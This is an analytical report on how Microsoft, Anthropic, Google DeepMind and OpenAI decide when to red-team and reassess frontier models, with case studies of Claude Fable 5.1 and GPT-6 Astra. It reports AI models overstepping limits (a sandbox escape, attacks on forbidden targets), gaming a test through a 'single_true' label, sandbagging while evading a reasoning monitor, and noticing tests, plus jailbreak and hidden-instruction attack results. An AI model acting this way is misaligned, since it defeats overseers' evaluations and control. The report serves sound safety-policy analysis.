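Microsoft also brings in outsiders when its own staff lack the knowledge or time. In the year covered by the transparency report, it worked with ten firms that had general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming. It also worked with eight firms and government research institutes on severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

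*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a group of universities, researchers and regional experts, on 27 July 2026. Siva Kumar works on the AI Red Team, and he and his co-authors had asked in the 2025 paper whether people from many backgrounds could help adapt red-teaming to other languages and cultures. EXTRA funds 18 university labs on six continents and aims to fill gaps in specialist and regional knowledge.

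The funding is unrestricted, so the labs can choose their own research questions. This makes them more independent, but it also means Microsoft can't count on a particular lab to test a particular product before launch. Microsoft says it is still building up direct help with red-teaming, and its transparency report does not list a test by an EXTRA member as a condition of any release.

### When a team rates its own product too low

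Microsoft's developers could unintentionally bypass the central red team by underestimating a product's risks, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update. For example, they might accurately describe a general assistant as a tool for answering questions but not foresee that people would use it for medical advice. Microsoft found that nearly one in five health conversations on Copilot involved people assessing their own symptoms. Its Sensitive Use criteria cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but applying them still depends on someone foreseeing the misuse.

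Factual questions help with this problem because developers with a deadline could more easily persuade themselves that a product is low-risk than deny that it sends emails or remembers conversations. Microsoft has also added quality control to its risk ratings, but the transparency report doesn't explain who checks the ratings, how many they check or how often they change one.

Microsoft has other safeguards against a mistaken rating. Responsible AI "champions" in the product groups help their colleagues apply the rules. Any employee can report a concern anonymously, and Microsoft recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI. For frontier models, experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside evaluators, and the framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight.

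After release, the Microsoft Security Response Center investigates problems that outsiders and employees report. It received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, over 600 of which became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft does not break these cases down by the product's original risk rating or by whether the AI Red Team had tested it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether products the central team didn't test cause more problems than they should.

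Checking a random sample of low-rated products would give Microsoft a better idea of how many are misrated before anyone got hurt. If 5% of 2,500 low-rated products were misrated, a random sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. At an error rate of 1%, the chance would fall to about 40%. Full red team operations on 50 products could take half the team's annual capacity, but an independent reviewer could compare the questionnaires with the products much faster and send only the suspicious ones to the red team. If Microsoft's quality control already works like this, the company could publish how many ratings it has raised.

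## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: when a new version needs a full assessment

Microsoft repeats its deeper assessment only when a model's risks change materially. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to plan new tests whenever a model had improved by a set amount or a set time had passed. Both have since replaced the set amount with wording such as "significantly more capable", so their own staff now decide how much improvement requires new tests.

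### Anthropic's compute and time triggers

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. These risk tiers were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to test for the abilities of the next level after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training, and also every three months.

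Effective compute measures a model's improvement by how much computing power the old training methods would have needed to achieve it. Suppose a developer trained its last model with 100 units of computing power and trains the next with 200, using methods that get twice as much out of each unit. The new model performs as well as one trained with the old methods on 400 units, so effective compute has quadrupled while actual computing power has only doubled.

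The three-month rule was meant to account for improvements made after a model's main training, as developers keep fine-tuning it, find better prompts and connect it to better software. Anthropic had no good way to measure how much these improvements added, so it set a fixed interval.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, split the process into two stages. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two findings was enough:

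- Automated tests in risky subjects showed an increase of at least four times in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment. Without such an order, the policy required further testing only when automated test results or elapsed time triggered it.

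For a full assessment, staff had to map the most likely threats and test a helpful-only model, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. Anthropic wanted the assessment finished within about a month. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below each capability threshold. If staff could not make that case, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

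The interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It said the delay had led to better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That was a large change for a three-day overrun, cutting the minimum scheduled rounds from four a year to two. But the reason has some merit, because a hurried test that underestimates a model is worse than a slightly late one. Some of the company's earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

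Anthropic called the risk of a substantial underestimate low, but in the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an employee who had worked on the policy said the tests had significantly underestimated the models. The employee added that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better tests would probably not have changed the outcome. The same discussion contains a complaint that Anthropic's new policy promises to check "routinely" whether six months have passed, which is weaker than promising a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The employee replied that the objection was hard to understand.

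### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released to the public, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

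Anthropic does not have to publish a new Risk Report for every release. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automating research. The policy gives no figure for "significantly" in either case.

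The schedule now applies to a document, the Risk Report, rather than a round of tests. The report has to describe the evaluations behind it, including those by outsiders "as appropriate", but Anthropic could meet the deadline without asking biologists to test anything again. The company argues that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI, an AI policy research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It adds that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how its competitors react.

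Anthropic's specialists write the Risk Reports, and colleagues criticise them. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks.

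A full outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic judges a model to have crossed that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The trust can request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

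These reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its evidence and reasoning. The policy does not require them to test the model. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind started with similar numbers. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It estimated that a sixfold increase would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The model grows less than the compute because developers usually increase the training data too, and the compute they need rises with both.

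Google DeepMind's capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. One of the first was the ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Staff use "early warning evaluations" to look for models approaching these levels. The evaluations have an alert threshold below the dangerous level, which is meant to leave time to act.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. The company can make an exception for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment if it meets both of these conditions:

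- It has meaningful new capabilities, or its performance has materially increased.
- The company believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

A version that runs faster but can't do anything new would not meet the first condition. A version that translates poetry much better might meet the first but not the second. If it were also much better at finding software flaws, it would probably meet both.

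To decide whether a new version needs a full assessment, staff compare it with the last checkpoint that had one. They look at its origin, size, kinds of input and scores on general benchmarks. They may also rerun a light version of the early warning evaluations, including automated tests. They make this comparison after each round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product.

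If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind staff assess how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and what risk it poses, with help from internal and outside experts "as needed". They then write a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, they may change the alert threshold instead. This makes sense when an old test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets the company decide for itself that an alert no longer applies. Anthropic's 2023 policy made this harder, because the company had to pause training if its security measures weren't ready, and it could not resume until it had built new evaluations and updated the public policy.

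Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a third-party summary of the model's documentation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level itself, Google DeepMind doesn't launch it externally until it has reviewed a detailed argument that it has made the risks manageable. In April 2026 the company also added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, to catch less extreme risks sooner.

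| Policy | What leads to a new assessment | Safety margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold, as a target |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Fourfold increase, six months of accumulated improvements, or the officer's decision | Informal forecasts of progress before the next round |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis for a "significantly more capable" model | No figure |
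| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 (2024) | Sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning | At least sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | First external release, then material changes that could undermine the case for safety | Adjustable alert thresholds, with no figure |

### How early an alert has to go off

A model can improve between tests, so the alert threshold has to be low enough that a model scoring just below it cannot reach the dangerous level before the next test.

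Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With the sixfold margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy, the alert goes off at 100 units. A model tested at 99 units passes. The next test is due after a fourfold increase, at 396 units, and the model sets off the alert. Its effective compute would still have to grow by about half to reach the dangerous level, so Anthropic could continue training while staff finished the tests. A threefold margin would be too small, because the alert would go off at 200 units, and a model that passed at 199 could reach 796, well above the dangerous level, before anyone tested it again.

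Google DeepMind's original framework used a factor of six for both the interval and the minimum margin. In the same example, a model that passed at 99 units could reach 594 by the next test, which would leave almost no time to respond. The company could avoid this by setting the alert lower than the minimum margin requires.

The calculation also assumes that testers can draw out everything the model can do. If poor prompting made a model appear to have half its real effective compute, a model at 198 units would pass as if it were at 99. By the next test it would be at 792 units, well past the dangerous level. Anthropic's earlier tests left out some techniques, and that omission could have used up the whole margin if its models had been closer to the thresholds.

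Nobody knows where the dangerous level lies on this scale. A biology test produces a score, and the developer has to estimate how much it would rise with four times the effective compute. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It relied instead on past observations and rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk while models improved smoothly, but expected it might need proper predictions later.

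The speed of progress determines which trigger comes first. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that rate, effective compute only triples in six months, so the six-month trigger would come before the fourfold one. Anthropic's example of doubled progress is an 81-fold increase in a year. The fourfold trigger would then come first, in less than four months, and effective compute would have grown ninefold by six months.

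If tests took place only every six months, that model could cross a sixfold margin between them. A compute trigger would prompt a test sooner. Anthropic's current schedule has no such trigger, so the company would have to recognise for itself that the model had become significantly more capable. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alerts if progress makes the margin inadequate, but it would also have to notice in time.

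### Claude Fable 5 and its upgrade

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and the one for its upgrade, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Vetted users can also get each model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos. The upgrade came twelve weeks after Fable 5, so the old six-month trigger would have required a comprehensive assessment only if Fable 5 had not had one.

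The fourfold trigger might have required a full assessment of Fable 5.1, which was a bigger change than its name suggests. On a test of scientific work done at the command line, it scored 52.6% against Fable 5's 24.7%, according to Anthropic figures reported by TechSpot. On a similar test of coding work, it scored 55.8% against 42%. These scores don't convert into effective compute, but they are strong evidence of more than a minor change.

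Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 both report a wide range of tests. The company calls two of its chemical and biological capability thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

| Area | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September |
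| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Human-run and automated tests. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and judged it below CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. | Human-run and automated tests. Anthropic reached the same conclusion, with some uncertainty. |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic's tests and outside tests by METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, put the model well below human engineers. | Anthropic again put the model well below its human researchers, and METR's findings were consistent with this. |
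| Cyberattacks | Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's abilities. It scored modestly above its predecessor, Mythos Preview. | The model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's tests. |
| Cyber safeguards | Anthropic's red team, the UK institute, other outsiders and participants in a bug bounty tried to break them. | Anthropic and outsiders tried to break them, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical failure. |
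| Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Very low risk | Low risk |

Most of the September results were new. Except where noted, the evaluations in the system card used the final version of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. In its summary of the biological tests, Anthropic does not identify any expert result reused from June.

Anthropic placed both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 between CB-1 and CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological protections as Fable 5. It adjusted the cyber filters because the new model's cyber abilities had grown. The filters still aimed to block largely the same dangerous requests, except that they allowed searches for flaws in source code. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin that would also block some harmless requests. It also built on its previous analysis of the risk from automated research by asking how the new model changed the latest Risk Report.

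Testing the upgrade again revealed behavior that old results could not have shown. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The model also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

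In an automated test, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran a campaign to influence simulated people and scored within the range for a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test had apparently become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models. Rerunning it on the next version would take little effort but probably wouldn't show whether that version belongs in the higher tier.

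The misalignment rating, by contrast, rose because Anthropic had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. New information can therefore make a risk rating outdated even if the model has not changed.

Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 5, released three weeks after Fable 5, for several catastrophic risks even though it was less capable than the company's best models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5. The current policy would not have required a separate analysis for a model like that.

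### When developers can reuse old results

Reusing results saves specialists' time. In 2023 Anthropic expected world-class specialists to spend "at least many dozens of hours" per subject trying to get dangerous help from a protected model in the next tier. If that meant 60 hours for each of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, testing one release would take 300 hours. Doing this for Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 would have taken 900 hours in twelve weeks. If two versions are almost identical, those hours would be better spent on a new danger or a longer test of the next big model.

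Results from a stronger model can also cover a weaker one. If specialists can't get a certain kind of weapons advice from Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, they probably won't get it from a model that is weaker at biology. This only works for abilities, because a weaker model may have worse safeguards or behave less predictably. Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Sonnet 5 as very low but higher than that from previous Sonnet models. A developer that reused the biology results would still need to test the new model's safeguards and behavior.

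The main danger is that small changes add up. Suppose a developer releases five updates and each raises effective compute by 35%. Each update looks minor compared with the version before it, but together they multiply effective compute by almost four and a half. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by comparing each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, as Google DeepMind still does.

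Anthropic's current rule is less protective. It compares a new model with every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed, and a system card can count as such an analysis. If each small update came with a short analysis, the point of comparison would move up every time. Five updates could then pass without any being "significantly more capable" than the last, even if experts had tested only the first. The regular Risk Reports should eventually catch this, provided their writers check the age of the expert evidence as well as the latest automated scores.

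A model can also become more dangerous after release without being changed, because people discover better prompts, connect it to new tools or learn to make several copies work together. If one expert fails to get dangerous advice from a model in June, another may still get it in December. This is why Anthropic's earlier calendar trigger applied to existing models as well as new ones. In 2023 Anthropic also promised to stop offering a released model to new customers if the model turned out to be able to pass the danger tests after all.

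Developers could make reused results easier to judge by publishing which version the experts tested, when they tested it, how much the model has changed since and when the result expires. Without these details, readers of a system card may mistake an old result for a new one.

### How companies' promises to look for unknown dangers score

Like regression tests, all these triggers can miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Open-ended red-teaming is one way to look for such dangers, but few companies firmly commit to it.

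*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks that twelve AI companies published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons and quotations for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

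Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, the part of the study that covers open-ended red-teaming. Their frameworks concentrated on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks and did not define a process for finding new ones. The median score for risk identification overall was 16%. A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 47%, so much of the shortfall exists because companies have not adopted commitments that others have already made.

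These companies may still do open-ended testing despite their low scores, because Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, which may differ from what a company does in practice. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 before it published any such framework. The researchers also assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement. Their benchmark came from an earlier SaferAI proposal, and Siméon Campos, who co-wrote that proposal, also worked on the grading. Someone who thought nuclear power was the wrong model for AI might use different criteria and reach different scores.

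The researchers found vague language throughout the frameworks, including "may consider" and "as appropriate" in passages about important decisions. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. They published their grades in December 2025, before Anthropic dropped its fourfold trigger and before Google DeepMind released version 3.1, so the grades do not reflect either company's current rules.

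## GPT-6 Astra: who tested a model rated Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest tier in its safety rules, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that tier, and the company released it two days later. OpenAI's own security experts, the UK AI Security Institute and at least four other outside organisations tested the model. The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict its cyber features. But OpenAI's rules did not require any of the expert tests, so the company decided who would examine the model.

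### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI currently tracks three categories of ability. To qualify, an ability must be measurable and could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. The harm must also be new compared with what was possible with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

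| Category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
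| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI's biology levels closely resemble Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development.

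Every model the framework covers goes through automated evaluations before deployment. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a tier. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can also ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

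The panel therefore decides how to allocate the experts' limited time. No tier automatically requires a deep dive, and OpenAI promises outside tests only if it thinks a deployment warrants them and only "when available and feasible".

If a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second report on its safeguards. The panel then recommends deployment, further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do this, it must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

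An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the 2025 version with a more sensible structure and more attention to models that OpenAI uses internally. Its main complaint is that the framework does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

### Four weeks from first warning to launch

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve security.

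Early in August, OpenAI saw large advances in Astra's cyber abilities. Based on automated evaluations and expert assessments, it concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra launched four weeks after the first warning, whereas OpenAI had spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4.

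OpenAI used the time to train Astra to refuse more cyber requests and to add monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. It initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. It also delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It later described Astra's safeguards at length and judged them sufficient, but the framework had not yet defined the Critical standard, so outsiders have no standard to compare them with.

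In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI does not seem to have published it by the end of November, nearly three months after Astra's release, so it used the Critical tier for the first time under the old rules.

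The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the framework, in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### The testers and their results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes many automated evaluations and the following tests by experts and outside organisations. Most comparisons are with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

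| Tester | What they tested | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's security experts | Unaided attacks on a browser and an operating system | Astra broke into both |
| Irregular, a security company | Three sets of cyberattack tasks | In the set using real products, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded |
| SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation | Biological knowledge, research tasks and refusals | Astra got the highest virology scores SecureBio had recorded, but did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two other tests |
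| UK AI Security Institute | Respect for limits, and abilities that could help a model evade monitoring | Astra attacked forbidden targets in some simulations, and the institute could not finish its monitoring tests |
| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Deception and sabotage in six simulated settings | Astra rarely misbehaved, but often noticed that it was in a test |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in outside material | With 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
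| Four private red-teaming organisations | Ways around the safeguards | They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure |

Irregular's results alone would not have strongly supported a Critical rating. Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as its predecessor, including some that required attacking browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it failed all seven of the hardest ones, and the definition of Critical refers to "many hardened" systems. OpenAI's experts, by contrast, saw Astra break into well-defended software. The targets and time limits may have differed, which would explain the disagreement. OpenAI took the more cautious view of the mixed evidence.

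The UK institute found that Astra sometimes oversteps limits, which OpenAI's own test did not show. OpenAI built a test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, with extremely hard tasks and a tempting shortcut through off-limits systems. Astra never took the shortcut. The institute simulated a difficult cyber exercise in which someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

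The institute was still investigating whether Astra attacked only because it had detected that the targets were not real. It also had not finished testing how well Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent. OpenAI launched Astra before this work was complete, as it had launched GPT-4 before ARC could test the final version.

Apollo had three days with a near-final checkpoint and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples included a mention of possible testing. Given the short access and the high rate of test awareness, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave outside these tests.

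### Why the experts gave the model no ideas

For the browser and operating system tests, OpenAI let its experts supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but told them not to share expert knowledge with it or influence the direction of its research. Expert red-teamers usually contribute their own ideas about where a system might fail.

OpenAI imposed this rule because the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do without human intervention. Security researchers working with an AI agent normally point it towards a promising part of the software, build on its ideas and steer it away from dead ends. If the experts had done this with Astra, OpenAI could not have told how much of a successful attack was due to the model.

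Astra started with the target's source code, working copies of the software, common research tools and a goal. It could search the web and use up to 64 subagents, which are AI agents that work on parts of a task. In the browser test, it found several previously unknown flaws and produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

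Software that checked only whether the attack worked would have recorded a success at 29 hours, against a weaker target than the one people use. The experts' knowledge was therefore essential, even though they were not allowed to share it with the model. Their discovery led OpenAI to give Astra a new target, which is a form of human direction but much less help than a hint about where to look.

Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's accounts of this attack differ slightly. *Path to Astra* says that Astra combined several flaws, while the system card, published two days later, says that the model found several but needed only one.

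OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" tests of this kind, but it describes only two and does not say how many experts took part. One success is enough to prove that Astra can break into well-defended software, so unreported failures would not undermine that finding. They would matter for deciding whether it can do so against "many" systems.

The rule against helping also means that the tests probably underestimate what a skilled criminal could do with Astra if its safeguards failed, because a criminal would give the model every useful hint. To measure that danger, OpenAI would need a separate test in which experts worked with the model as closely as they could.

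### Automated tests that wore out

OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests, a set of hacking puzzles and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, because its models scored too close to the maximum to tell apart. It replaced the tests with newer benchmarks and the expert assessments.

Some of the newer benchmarks are already close to saturation. ExploitBench, which OpenAI had already used for GPT-5.6 Sol, measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. On SRE-Bench, which OpenAI added for Astra, the model solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts.

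The ExploitBench score may also be too high, because Astra's training data could have included the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training cutoff. Astra's best success rate on this version was 31.5%, so the test can still measure improvement in later models, at least until their training data includes these flaws too.

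OpenAI retired two biology tests for other reasons. One asked models to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that only one was correct. Some checkpoints inferred this from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI found the problem by studying transcripts of the test. The scores alone would not have revealed it. The other test used one AI model's predictions to grade another's designs, so a model could score well by copying the grader's mistakes.

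Even a good test may fail if the model deliberately does badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told it to hide what it was doing, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it cheated on its real evaluations, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to cheat.

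### Biology thresholds from 14 experts

OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and chemistry. Specialists did much of their work beforehand, helping to build the four automated tests used for this rating. For one test, scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then added realistic mistakes for a model to find. Twelve other scientists with doctorates took the test. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, a score that would beat about 80% of them, and Astra scored 48.4%.

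Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, but one of those results depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a correct answer, because a user who got around the refusals might obtain the information. That score was 90%. The adjustment probably overestimates what Astra knows, but without it, a model could appear less dangerous just because it refused more often.

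The tests for the Critical tier are newer and have no established human score for comparison. In them, models predict the results of biological experiments, mostly from unpublished data. OpenAI set the thresholds for three of the four tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called this difficult and expects to change both the tests and the thresholds.

| What the model has to predict | Provisional threshold | Astra's best score |
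| --- | --- | --- |
| How well altered versions of a harmless virus shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How readily certain bat coronaviruses enter animal cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

Fourteen people are a small group for such an important decision, and OpenAI does not report how much they disagreed. This may not have mattered much for Astra, because OpenAI could have lowered the protein threshold by almost a third, or the coronavirus threshold by almost 40%, without changing the result. The virus-shell test was closer, and lowering its threshold by 12% would have put it right at Astra's score. On the mutation test, where lower scores are better, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.35, which was better than Astra. A future model that scores near one of these thresholds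 will be much harder to judge.

SecureBio's review shows that experts can find possible problems that an automated score misses. On a test of evading biosecurity screening, a helpful-only version of Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen receive full marks. SecureBio's experts then read the answer and were unsure whether it would work in practice, because they found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability.

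OpenAI is also preparing for models that might reach Critical in biology. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to discuss which abilities to test and which safeguards to add.

### How hard testers tried to break the safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets around a model's safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra with known jailbreaks, variations on them, and automated searches for new ones. In the cyber tests, neither the known jailbreaks nor their variations led to a successful attack on ExploitBench, but the searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing.

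One part of this automated work used about 200,000 hours of computing time, or almost 23 years on a single AI chip. That figure covers only Astra's computing, not that of the models attacking it. OpenAI doesn't say how many human testers looked for jailbreaks or how long they spent, so readers can't judge how much of the search depended on expert effort.

The four private red-teaming organisations had worked with OpenAI before and combined human testers with automated methods. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer of protection had blocked a request. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI judged a jailbreak's severity by how much prohibited help it unlocked and then by how much of the model's ability survived. A jailbreak that worked for only a few requests, or made Astra much less competent, might therefore not have counted.

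SecureBio instead sent individual requests to the protected version of Astra, which refused 82.9% of those it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the answers it gave to the rest may have carried little risk. Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These results don't contradict the private organisations' findings, because a model can resist a general-purpose jailbreak and still answer some requests that it should refuse.

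### What OpenAI reran for Sol and Luna

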